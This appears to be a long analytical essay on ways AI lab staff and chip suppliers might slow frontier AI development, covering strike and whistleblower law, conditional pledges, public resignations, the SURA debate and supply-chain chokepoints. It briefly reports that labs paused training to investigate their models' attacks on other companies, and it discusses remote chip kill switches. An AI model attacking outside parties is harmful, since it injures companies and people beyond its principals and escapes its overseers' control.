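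An unfair labor practice is a breach of the Act itself, such as punishing someone for organising, and employers may not permanently replace workers who strike over one. Labor Notes' *The Hows, Whys, and Whats of ULP Strikes* (2022) therefore recommends presenting a walkout as a protest against such a practice where possible. The security guards' union did this, accusing contractors of bargaining in bad faith and of retaliating against members. If an AI company illegally fired the organisers of a safety group, their colleagues would have more protection in a strike over the firings than in one over safety. But they would be taking a risk, because the NLRB might later decide that the firings were legal.

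A worse problem for a research strike is that US law protects full strikes but not partial ones, in which workers do only some of their duties, as Landry (2016) explains in *Fair Responses to Unfair Labor Practices*. In 1999 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) applied this rule to teaching assistants at Yale University, who had withheld their students' grades while continuing their other work. Researchers who made minor updates to Gemini but withheld their best ideas would be doing much the same. A proposal from the NLRB General Counsel (2016), the agency's chief prosecutor, would have protected more kinds of repeated strike, but only if workers stopped work completely each time.

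The Act also excludes supervisors, including people who use their own judgement to assign work, direct a team, or hire and discipline others. The Supreme Court has excluded managers who shape company policy too. The Act therefore tends to give the least protection to the employees with the most leverage. It covers a junior engineer, but may not cover a researcher who leads a team and doesn't cover a senior leader such as Jeff Dean.

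### A research strike at DeepMind

British law covers DeepMind's London staff and would treat a research strike quite differently. In Britain, a strike usually breaks the strikers' employment contracts, and the employer could ordinarily sue the union that organised it. Parliament has protected unions from such lawsuits if they act over a trade dispute and follow the rules on ballots and notice.

A 1992 Act defines a trade dispute as a dispute between workers and their own employer that relates wholly or mainly to certain subjects, including pay and conditions, dismissals, the allocation of work, discipline, and whether the employer recognises a union. The list does not cover what the employer sells or who it sells to.

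The Court of Appeal dealt with a similar problem in 1977, when a union at the BBC threatened to stop the broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa in protest at apartheid. The court held that this wasn't a trade dispute. But one of the judges, Lord Denning, suggested it might have become one if the staff had first asked for a contract that excused them from working on broadcasts to South Africa.

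DeepMind's staff have asked for individual employees to be able to refuse on moral grounds to contribute to a project, which is a demand about their own working conditions. They also want Google to stop supplying two militaries, and a court might well decide that the dispute was mainly about that. The law has become stricter since 1977, when a trade dispute needed only some connection with working conditions. A judge in a later case warned that a union can't turn a political dispute into a trade dispute simply by asking the employer to write its demand into contracts. A strike over Google's refusal to recognise the union would have a stronger legal basis.

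The union would then have to ballot the members it wanted to take action, asking separately about strikes and about action short of a strike. A research strike would fall into the second category. The Employment Rights Act 2025 shortened the notice unions must give employers from 14 days to ten and extended the life of a successful ballot from six months to a year. The Act also provides for abolishing the rule that at least half of eligible members must vote.

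If the union did all this, it would be automatically unfair for Google to dismiss people for taking part. But Google could refuse to pay them. In 1989 the Court of Appeal ruled that a London council owed nothing to a housing officer who had done all his work except answering councillors' enquiries, because the council had warned him that it wouldn't accept partial work. So once Google knew who the strikers were, they could lose their pay, and keeping it is one of the main attractions of a research strike.

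A union doesn't need recognition to call a lawful strike. If DeepMind's staff still wanted recognition, they would need a majority of the votes in a ballot. The 2025 Act removes an older rule that the votes in favour must also equal at least 40% of the bargaining unit, or about 480 of DeepMind's 1,200 staff.

Google employees in California who joined the same research strike would be in a much worse position. Google could fire them for a partial strike whatever its aim. To get any protection, they would have to stop work completely, over something close enough to their own working conditions, and even then Google could hire permanent replacements. In Britain, staff who began a research strike secretly, without their union's backing, would generally lose the right to claim unfair dismissal. The law there favours an open strike, though the union's notice doesn't have to name the people taking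 part.

### Whistleblower protection

Unlike strike laws, which protect people who withhold their work, whistleblower laws protect people who reveal something. The most relevant US law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

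The Act covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Other employees in California must rely on an older law, which protects them if they report conduct they reasonably believe is illegal.

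Neither law would clearly have protected the three researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026. California's AI law doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR among the parties employees may report to. Balesni did raise his worries with a board member, but a proposal for an industry agreement on readable reasoning is quite different from a report of a specific danger.

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects staff in every kind of job who report dangers to anyone's health or safety, among other things. It protects reports to the employer or a regulator much more readily than disclosures to the press. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act.

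Companies may still be able to identify staff who report anonymously. Alexander warns that they check how often each employee has opened a leaked document, on the theory that an anxious whistleblower rereads it. He recommends first consulting Psst, a nonprofit that helps tech workers with the legal side of whistleblowing.

### Whether scarcity can replace legal protection

In November 2026 Alexander argued that AI researchers hardly need labour law. If a dozen top researchers threaten to leave, he wrote, the company will want to negotiate even if nothing forces it to. He accepts that staff who strike over an issue unrelated to their working conditions lose their protection against dismissal. But he thinks a company would be very reluctant to fire dozens of nearly irreplaceable people worth tens of millions of dollars each, and that doing so would be a public relations disaster.

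OpenAI's staff in November 2023 are good evidence for this. They defeated the board without help from any labour law.

OpenAI's dismissal of three well-known researchers in 2026 is evidence against Alexander's view. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an observer who says two of them led a very influential paper on reading models' reasoning. OpenAI dismissed them despite their prominence, and the dismissals made national news. But the case doesn't refute Alexander, because only three researchers were involved, rather than dozens, they hadn't threatened to strike, and OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

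The researchers who are hardest for a developer to lose are mostly those who make its models more capable. Many of the researchers who care most about safety work on safety, and a developer can probably lose several of them without delaying its next model.

Scarcity also helps researchers least when they start organizing. A dozen researchers can't threaten to leave together until they have talked to each other, and a company could fire the first two or three before the others had committed. The ban on firing people for concerted activity matters most at that stage. Alexander himself relies on it when he tells employees that the law would protect them for joining a group and planning demands.

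That protection is slow, however. The Google employees who lost their jobs over Project Nimbus in 2024 had no reported outcome from the labour board more than two years later. Alexander thinks slow courts help staff who try legally doubtful tactics, because AI may transform the world before a judge rules. But the same delay could make winning almost worthless for an employee whose company fired her illegally.

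A union needs majority support to be officially recognised. Jasmine Wang, one of the three fired researchers, guessed that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" made up 8% to 10% of employees at frontier developers, so a majority may be far off. But an informal group has fewer rights than a recognised union. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. In the US, only employees with a recognised union can insist on having a representative at an interview that might lead to discipline.

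Alexander is probably right about a large group that includes the people training the next model. A few safety researchers still looking for allies need legal protection much more than such a group does, and in the US they may not get it in time.

### Workers who acted for outsiders

Industrial workers have sometimes withheld their labour for the benefit of other people. In 1971 residents of a Sydney suburb asked the New South Wales branch of the Builders Labourers' Federation to help save Kelly's Bush, an area of waterside bushland, from a housing development. The union's members refused to work on the site. When the developer threatened to use non-union labour, union members on another of its projects promised to leave that building half finished.

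By the mid-1970s the union had imposed more than 40 of these "green bans", which held up projects worth an estimated A$3 billion. The bans ended after the union's national leadership took over the branch and expelled its leaders. But Kelly's Bush is still there, and the bans helped bring about laws to protect historic buildings.

Some of this carries over to AI. The labourers were in demand during a building boom, as AI researchers are now. They had already won better pay and conditions for themselves, which may have made members more willing to act for others. They also waited for residents to ask, so they could say they weren't imposing their own taste on the city. But AI staff have no equally obvious group to ask them for help.

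The labourers had two advantages that AI staff lack. They were organised across the city's building industry, so a property developer couldn't easily find another firm whose workers would do the job, whereas the Pentagon found one when Google left Project Maven. The property developer also couldn't move Kelly's Bush to a place with more cooperative builders, but an AI developer can move much of its research to another office.

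Workers at Lucas Aerospace, a British company that did much of its business with the military, tried persuasion. Facing job losses, their union representatives drew up a plan in 1976 for about 150 other products the company could make, including heat pumps and medical equipment. Management rejected it. The plan showed that employees can have detailed, practical ideas about what their company should do, but the workers never used a stoppage to force management to adopt it. Balesni's proposal on readable reasoning also relied on staff expertise and left the decision to the company.

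American dockers did stop work, and their boycott offers the clearest legal lessons. In January 1980 the International Longshoremen's Association told its members not to handle Soviet cargo, in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan. The dockers wanted nothing from their own employers. The Supreme Court decided two cases about the boycott in 1982.

In *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals*, an employer asked for an order halting the boycott while an arbitrator considered whether it broke the union's contract. The Court refused because a 1932 Act bars federal courts from issuing most orders against strikes, including political ones. In *Allied International*, an importer of Russian wood sued the union for its losses. The Court held that the boycott was illegal despite its political motive, because the union had put pressure on companies that were not involved in its dispute with the Soviet Union.

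A US union that went on strike to make Google drop the Pentagon as a customer could face a similar claim. It would have a stronger defence than the dockers did, because its dispute would be with Google over Google's own products. But the same law also forbids unions from striking to make one organisation stop doing business with another, so the union might be able to continue the strike and still owe damages for it.

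## Quitting, staying and conditional pledges

A researcher who stops work alone to slow AI development bears all the consequences herself, and her employer can usually find someone else to do the job. If several hundred colleagues stopped with her, the employer might have to slow down. But hundreds of researchers could all prefer to stop together and still keep working, because nobody wants to go first. Social scientists call this a collective action problem.

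### A game with two stable outcomes

Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers and would pause its next training run if at least 300 of them stopped work. Each researcher would give up $60,000 to see the pause happen. Stopping costs her $20,000 in lost pay if the pause happens, but if too few people stop, the company fires them, which costs each of them $100,000. These figures are made up. What she gains or loses depends on how many of her colleagues stop:

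| Colleagues who stop | If she stops | If she carries on |
|---|---|---|
| 298 or fewer | −$100,000 | $0 |
| Exactly 299 | +$40,000 | $0 |
| 300 or more | +$40,000 | +$60,000 |

If nobody else stops, any employee who stops would lose $100,000, so nobody stops. But once exactly 300 people have stopped, none of them wants to go back, because the pause would collapse if any one of them did, and none of the other 700 gains by joining. Both outcomes are stable, so the same people with the same wishes could end up in either.

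In the bottom row, she does best by letting others take the risk. But if she would pay $30,000 to avoid letting her colleagues down, carrying on while they stop is worth only $30,000 to her, so she would rather join them. She would still have to be about 91% sure that enough of them would stop, because she loses so much if she is wrong.

### Granovetter's crowd

People differ in how many others must already have acted before they will act themselves. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), where he called that number a person's threshold.

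His example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows, because everyone else will join only after at least two people have rioted. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. The members of the two crowds want almost exactly the same things, though an observer would probably think the first crowd was full of radicals and the second was peaceful.

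So the fact that AI researchers have never stopped work together doesn't necessarily mean they are unwilling. They may only lack a few people who would join once the first person stopped.

### The conditional pledge

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, would let researchers commit to a pause without going first. Each would promise to stop working on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier developer signed the same promise. The proposal doesn't specify either number. It is modeled on a recent moratorium in which synthetic biologists agreed to halt their own work on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

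A signatory could walk away without quitting by taking a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, by walking out against company policy, or by coming to work and refusing to do anything except safety research.

The organisers would first survey staff to find out whether enough of them would sign any version of the pledge. If so, they would set up a secure website where people signed with their real names and proved where they worked. The site would keep the names secret and publish them only if the condition was met. Until then it would publish only a running count for each company, under labels such as "Org. A", so that signatories could see when the condition was close to being met and prepare. Anyone could withdraw, and people who changed employers would be expected to.

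The pledge removes the worst outcome in the game above, because if too few people sign, nobody stops and nobody loses $100,000. It also avoids the gap in Granovetter's second crowd, because people who sign in secret don't have to join one at a time. A pledge with a trigger of N can succeed if at least N people would each act alongside N − 1 others. In the second crowd, a trigger of two would fail, but any trigger from three to 100 would work.

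A pledge can't make people willing to act. If every threshold in the original crowd were twice as high, running from 0 to 198, no trigger above one would succeed. A pledge also doesn't stop people from leaving the risk to others. A researcher who expects 300 colleagues to sign can still do better by not signing. Organisers could set a higher trigger so that each signature is more likely to matter, but then it would take fewer refusals to make the pledge fail.

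People may also sign and then not act. Publishing the names would embarrass them, but nobody could make them walk out, and by then their managers would know who they were and could offer them money or threaten to fire them. If a pause needs 300 people and a fifth of the signatories back out, a pledge triggered at 300 signatures would get only 240 people to walk out. Those 240 would then be in the top row of the table. To get 300, the organisers would need 375 signatures, and they would have to guess the dropout rate in advance.

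A pledge is much less likely to take effect if it requires enough signatures at every developer. The proposal provisionally lists seven: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each had an independent 80% chance of reaching the required number of signatures, the chance that all seven would do so would be about 21%. Without the two Chinese companies, it would be about 33%. The real odds might be better, because success at one company would probably encourage staff at others. But researchers in China may face government scrutiny and penalties worse than losing a job, and the proposal raises the question of whether a version without them would still be worthwhile. Leaving them out would make signing less attractive to anyone who fears that Chinese developers would catch up.

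The site also faces serious practical barriers. It would have to confirm where people worked without alerting their employers, and according to the proposal itself, there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address. If people fear a leak, the cautious will wait for others to sign safely, so Granovetter's problem will recur at the signing stage. Visas add to the fear. The proposal cites an estimate that about two-thirds of top AI researchers in the US were educated abroad, though many of them have since become citizens or permanent residents.

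The proposal claims that even a failed pledge would be useful, because it would show that governments can't rely on the industry to restrain itself. That is partly right, but few researchers signing could also mean that they weren't very worried or didn't trust the website, and a company would certainly say that they weren't very worried.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic without waiting for anyone else. He announced his resignation in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which draws on his Wall Street Journal interview, he had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because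 of its reputation for safety. He found its efforts sincere, but decided that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at most tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic had but were racing to be first because they trusted nobody else to be careful. He was hopeful about agreements between American developers, which he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made more feasible. Preventing a global race might require greater sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable, according to the text of the thread in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*.

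He also accepted that his leaving would not slow the race by itself, as Indulgexpress notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. His thread ends by asking whether researchers should keep their heads down or "call for different conditions". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reads this as a call for other employees to follow him, but they could call for different conditions without resigning.

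Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (also reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

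Their agreement can fairly be attributed to Coxon, since both were answering him. So can Dario Amodei's statement, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". paddo (2026) points out in *I Agree With Jacob* that Amodei then published a plan to keep building. By paddo's count, the thread had 169 million views within five days. That was 28 times as many as the 2024 resignation of Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI.

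It is harder to credit Coxon with the industry's new interest in slowing down. More than 1,000 employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some training to investigate their models' attacks on other companies. According to Nolan, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote two days before Coxon resigned that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. Coxon probably sped up a change that had already begun. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff appeared two days after he left, which suggests its founders took advantage of his resignation, though they had presumably been planning it for longer.

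Coxon has also pledged to donate his equity, according to the contents list of *AI #195*, a newsletter by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The pledge makes his warning harder to dismiss as self-interested, but it also shows how much a colleague who wanted to do the same might have to give up.

Other public resignations have had more specific results. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement never to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them. Kokotajlo had a specific practice to reveal, which OpenAI could easily change, whereas Coxon objected to the company's whole business. An Anthropic safety researcher who left earlier in 2026 to work on poetry also warned in general terms that the world was in danger, with no obvious effect on the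 company.

### "Stop unilaterally and raise awareness"

That autumn, people worried about AI argued over whether Coxon had set a good example. Scott Alexander named the strategy "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA, in a post opposing it. As he defines it, SURA includes the view that employees who take the risk seriously should quit, whatever their role and however responsible their employer is compared with its rivals. Companies and countries should stop too, under this definition, even if they expect everyone else to keep racing.

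Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, reconstructs Alexander's argument roughly like this:

1. A worldwide pause in AI development would be best, and people should work towards it.
2. It probably won't happen, so much of the hope for a good outcome depends on what AI companies do without one.
3. Without a pause, it helps if the leading companies take alignment seriously.
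4. If those companies stop and their worried employees quit, the world loses its fallback in order to improve the chance of a pause.
5. That makes sense only if some combination of other things is true: alignment is nearly hopeless, at least in a race; racing is wrong in itself; racing wastes valuable time; or resignations help bring about a pause.
6. SURA actually makes a pause less likely too.

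Alexander calls the pause "Plan A" and the fallback "Plan C". Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes Plan C as a race in which the careful companies build as long a lead as possible, then stop near the point where AI becomes truly dangerous and use that lead to work on safety. They release the result just before less careful companies catch up.

Mowshowitz accepts the second premise, which he thinks is Alexander's strongest, but disputes the fourth. He agrees that the fallback would suffer if every careful company stopped, but thinks one more resignation would have a much smaller effect. He expects moderate versions of SURA to help even if no pause comes, though he isn't certain. He also thinks the world can have a good mix of strategies without each person following both, so some people can quit while others stay. He thinks it is obvious that people who leave and raise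 the alarm do some good.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) objects that few people hold the view Alexander criticises. A company could pause its capability research temporarily, move those staff to alignment or product work instead of firing them, and resume if nobody else stopped. Whether or not one company's pause would slow the field, an individual can do something similar. A pretraining researcher could ask to spend six months on safety and return to pretraining if no colleagues followed her. If her manager agreed, she would keep her job and most of her influence.

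Irving also doubts that it is easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do than to get them to pause unconditionally. Companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing, which they seldom do. This is less of a problem for the employees' pledge, because a website can count signatures and everyone can see when the threshold is reached. The problem returns after that, when signatories have to judge whether people at other companies have really stopped.

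Much of this disagreement is about facts, and a rough formula helps to separate them. Let p be the chance of a worldwide pause, and let A and C be the chances that humanity survives with and without one. Suppose a researcher's public resignation adds x to the chance of a pause, and her absence takes y off the chance of survival without one. If x and y are small, leaving does more good than staying when

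$$x(A - C) > (1 - p)\,y$$

If a pause has a 20% chance of happening, and humanity has a 95% chance of surviving with one and a 70% chance without one, leaving is better only if her resignation raises the chance of a pause (x) by at least 3.2 times as much as her absence lowers the chance of survival without a pause (y). If the chance of survival without a pause is only 10%, leaving is better even when x is slightly smaller than y. This is why Alexander's opponents are so often pessimists about alignment. Nobody has good estimates of x or y for anyone, including Coxon.

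The moral disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on the numbers. Mowshowitz says he is not a deontologist, someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their consequences, but he still finds it hard to see building something that might kill everyone as anything but evil. Buterin thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, a principle he learned partly from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s. The argument "We are the careful ones, so we must get there first" fails this test, because people at every company and in every country can believe they are the careful ones.

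Buterin claims only medium confidence in his views, but Coxon and Marks both describe reasoning very close to this at AI companies, so he is criticizing a position that people actually hold. Alexander could reply that some companies are more careful than others and that pretending not to know this would be dangerous. The principle is harder to apply when people's beliefs about themselves are sometimes true.

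Alexander returned to the subject on Astral Codex Ten later in November, when he urged AI staff to organise. He wrote that the argument had not settled whether worried employees should quit or stay, but had put him in touch with organisers on both sides. He didn't answer the moral objection there, but his practical advice was milder than his earlier post might suggest. He said people thinking of quitting could first threaten to leave unless they get what they want, and that those who do leave should draw public attention to it, as Coxon did.

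### When worried staff leave

Any influence Coxon had inside Anthropic ended when he left. How much that matters depends on what he could have achieved by staying and who replaces him.

Halberstadt (2026) argues in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* that plenty of talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so if someone worried about the risk turns down an alignment job, the company will hire someone just as good who doesn't care about the risk. Halberstadt offers no evidence that the replacement would be as good or as indifferent, and Hubinger and Marks show that at least some people in these jobs care a great deal. But the direction of the effect is plausible, because a campaign that persuades worried people not to apply leaves a less worried group of applicants.

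Resignations can also undermine a later stoppage. Suppose a stoppage needs 300 of a developer's 1,000 researchers, and exactly 300 are worried enough to join. If 100 of them quit in protest and only 10 of their 100 replacements share their worries, 210 remain. The resignations would have to persuade 90 other colleagues to make up the loss. A thread as widely read as Coxon's might persuade that many, but the hundredth resignation would get far less attention than the first.

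The case for staying is strongest for people who work on safety, if their work helps. Some critics think it doesn't. According to Halberstadt, they argue that current alignment methods won't work on superintelligence and mainly make it easier for companies to release products. If they are right, a safety researcher who stays may be speeding up AI development.

A pretraining researcher in Coxon's position makes models more capable whatever she believes, so staying and worrying achieves little. But she is also among the employees whose absence would hurt the company most in a joint stoppage. If a pledge or a union is likely to succeed soon, she has a good reason to stay until it does. Otherwise, she may spend years helping to build what she fears while telling herself that she is keeping her influence.

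People who stay can lose their influence too. OpenAI fired Balesni, Korbak and Wang after they spent months arguing internally for changes. Hubinger and Marks were more outspoken in public, and Anthropic's chief executive largely agreed with the man they were defending. So how much an employee can say seems to depend on the employer and the subject.

Halberstadt suggests that people announce their red lines, the things that would make them resign, before taking these jobs. They should also try to coordinate with colleagues, since a joint resignation would carry more weight. Announcing red lines is a kind of conditional pledge that one person can make without a website, and it is triggered by the company's conduct instead of a number of signatures. It would also make it harder for employees to keep finding reasons to stay, particularly as their shares rise in value.

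## Chip makers and their suppliers

The Dutch company ASML is the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so it could cut off the supply by itself. Researchers, by contrast, could stop a frontier developer's work only if hundreds of them trusted one another enough to act together.

ASML controls a chokepoint, a point in a supply network that most of the flow must pass through and that one or a few parties control. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how governments can use chokepoints against other countries.

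### How a chokepoint works

Farrell and Newman argue that global economic networks tend to form around a few hubs. One of their examples is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks. European and American banks founded it in 1973 because they feared depending on a system that Citibank was building. Each bank that joined made SWIFT more useful to the others, and by 2016 about 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries used it. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with EU sanctions.

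Farrell and Newman call a state's ability to limit or punish others' use of a hub the chokepoint effect. A state has it under three conditions:

- The network has few hubs, and going around them is very difficult.
- The state has physical or legal control over the hubs, or the states that do will cooperate.
- Its laws and agencies allow it to order a hub to cut someone off.

According to Farrell and Newman, the US could monitor much of the internet's traffic, but it had no institutions that could make American companies cut another country off.

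Their theory is about states. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, offers a broader definition in which any "actor" can exploit its position in a network to bargain, so it would cover Nvidia and ASML. A company that owns a hub can stop selling without legal authority, but it needs a reason to give up the sales.

### From the chip to the mirror

Nvidia had over 90% of the market for specialised AI chips, according to figures from around 2024 cited by Gambacorta and Shreeti. Its programming platform, CUDA, helps it keep customers because most AI engineers already know it, and moving to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting code. Anthropic has already done much of this work because it uses four families of chips. OpenAI would have to do more of it and also find a supplier with enough chips to sell.

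Google, Amazon and AMD design the main alternatives to Nvidia's chips, but TSMC manufactures most of those too, so a developer that switches from Nvidia to Google still depends on TSMC. By a common estimate, TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories, but each factory has its own process, so a designer has to adapt a chip before it can be made there.

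Most AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the US. SK Hynix had more than half of the market in 2025.

TSMC prints its best chips with ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. ASML developed them in an alliance with TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and Aguirre considers that alliance essential to the technology's success. The machines focus light with mirrors that only the German company Zeiss makes.

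| Supplier | Share | Nearest substitute | Replacement time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Over 90% of AI chips, around 2024 | Chips from Google, Amazon or AMD | Months for a developer that already uses them, otherwise one to two years |
| Google, Amazon, AMD | Small overall, large at Anthropic | Nvidia | Months, if Nvidia has chips to spare |
| TSMC | About 90% of the most advanced chips | Samsung, Intel | Two to four years |
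| SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all high-bandwidth memory | Each other; CXMT in China | One to two years if one stops, longer if all three do |
| ASML | All EUV machines | Older machines, at higher cost per chip | Five to ten years, perhaps more |
| Zeiss | All mirrors for EUV machines | None | Similar to ASML's |

The replacement times are rough estimates, and the last two are little more than guesses, since nobody has had to replace ASML or Zeiss. China is trying to replace them, and its engineers had reportedly built a prototype EUV machine by late 2025, but it had not yet produced a working chip.

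### New chips and installed chips

Suppose a developer has 400,000 chips and plans to add another 400,000 at a steady rate over the next year. If every supplier stops selling to it today, it will end the year with 400,000 chips instead of 800,000. The effect will be small at first, with about 4% less computing than planned during the first month, but over the whole year the developer will have a third less. If it finds another supplier after ten weeks, it will have lost about 9% of the computing it expected in that time.

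In the meantime, the developer can train a new model on the chips it has, or move some from serving customers to research. A refusal to sell therefore slows the developer's growth but does not stop its work, unless it was waiting for those chips to start a training run.

Switching off installed chips would immediately stop everything running on them, including the service to customers. But suppliers don't advertise a way to do this, and Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips had no kill switch and shouldn't have one. A 2024 paper by academics and people in the industry, including some at OpenAI, proposed building such controls. According to HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*, one version would let a regulator disable chips remotely. In another, each chip would carry a licence that a regulator had to renew periodically. The licence would let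 an outsider withhold the use of chips already installed. It would also give hackers an attractive target, and repressive governments a way to shut down projects they disliked.

Suppliers further up the supply chain would take longer to replace, but their refusal would also take longer to hurt a developer. If ASML stopped selling machines, TSMC could keep making chips with the ones it has, and developers might not notice for a year or more. If Zeiss stopped making mirrors, ASML would first use up its stock. ASML could act faster by withholding repairs and spare parts. Vipra and Myers West report that by 2023 ASML already needed the Dutch government's permission to maintain certain machines in China.

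### Why suppliers keep selling

Suppliers near the top of the chain also can't easily target AI developers alone. ASML's machines are used to make chips for phones and laptops as well as for AI, and ASML has no say in which ones a factory makes.

| Supplier | Could it act alone? | Could it single out one developer? | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Yes against OpenAI, less so against Anthropic | Yes, though the developer might rent Nvidia chips from a cloud | Little if others buy the chips, most of its revenue if it refuses everyone |
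| Google, Amazon, AMD | Only against a developer that relies on them | Yes | A customer, and often the value of an investment in it |
| TSMC | Yes | Partly, by refusing certain designs | Several of its largest customers |
| Memory makers | No, all three would have to stop | Hardly, because they sell to chip designers | Their most profitable product |
| ASML, Zeiss | Yes | No | Most of their advanced chipmaking business |

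Nvidia is in an especially strong position to refuse a single developer when chips are scarce, because it can sell to others instead. If it refused to sell OpenAI 100,000 chips at $40,000 each, it would give up a $4 billion sale, but it could sell the same chips to Meta or xAI and lose almost nothing. This kind of refusal does the least for safety, since the chips would still train someone else's models. To slow the whole industry, Nvidia would have to leave the chips unsold and lose everything it could have earned from them.

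Four of the five questions therefore have fairly encouraging answers, at least for some suppliers, but suppliers mostly don't want to constrain developers. Nvidia keeps more than 70% of its revenue after paying to make its products, according to Gambacorta and Shreeti's figures. It has also invested tens of billions of dollars in developers that buy its chips, so constraining them would hurt it as both an investor and a seller.

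Investors expect a slowdown in AI development to cost suppliers money. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, though not for a halt to training. The following Monday, Nvidia's shares fell 3%, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Nvidia's drop erased roughly $150 billion of its market value. Asianet Newsable's *Chip Stocks Slide After Anthropic Calls For AI Industry Slowdown* reports falls of 3.8% for Samsung and over 5% for SK Hynix. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called the doomsday scenarios about AI totally unfounded.

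Google is a partial exception, since Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supports a slower pace. But Google competes with the developers that rent its chips. If it refused to supply Anthropic on safety grounds, Anthropic could reasonably suspect Google of trying to get rid of a rival.

Company law probably gives Nvidia more than enough room to refuse a sale. Its directors owe duties to shareholders, but courts in Delaware, where the company is incorporated, rarely overrule directors who can give a plausible business reason. Nvidia could argue that an AI disaster would destroy its market. Its case would be weaker if it said it was giving up profits for the sake of humanity. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court held that the directors of Craigslist, an ordinary for-profit company, had to promote its value for stockholders.

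Competition law is harder to predict. US law usually lets a company choose its customers, though a dominant company may break the law if it refuses to sell in order to protect its dominance. EU law is stricter, which matters for ASML and Zeiss. In 1974 the European Court of Justice ruled against Commercial Solvents, a dominant chemicals supplier that had cut off an Italian drug maker. A dominant supplier can defend a refusal by showing an objective justification, but no court has decided whether fear of a customer's AI models would be one. Regulators already watch the chip industry for refusals to supply. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to block Nvidia's purchase of the chip designer Arm, arguing that Nvidia could deny Arm's designs to its competitors, and the deal collapsed.

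A threat to withhold chips would also encourage customers to leave. The banks that founded SWIFT feared depending on Citibank, and Google, Amazon and Meta now design their own chips partly to depend less on Nvidia. If Nvidia withheld chips over safety even once, every developer would have another reason to design its own, and Nvidia would have less leverage the next time.

No chip supplier is publicly known to have refused or rationed supply because it thought a developer was unsafe. Rationing for other reasons is common. In 2023 chips were so scarce that Elon Musk called them "considerably harder to get than drugs", and Microsoft was reportedly rationing access to its own hardware. Vipra and Myers West mention that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, called that year for suppliers to sell chips only to companies that could show they used AI safely and ethically. Nothing suggests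 that Nvidia adopted his proposal. A supplier could have attached conditions privately, and neither side would have much reason to disclose them.

### Export controls

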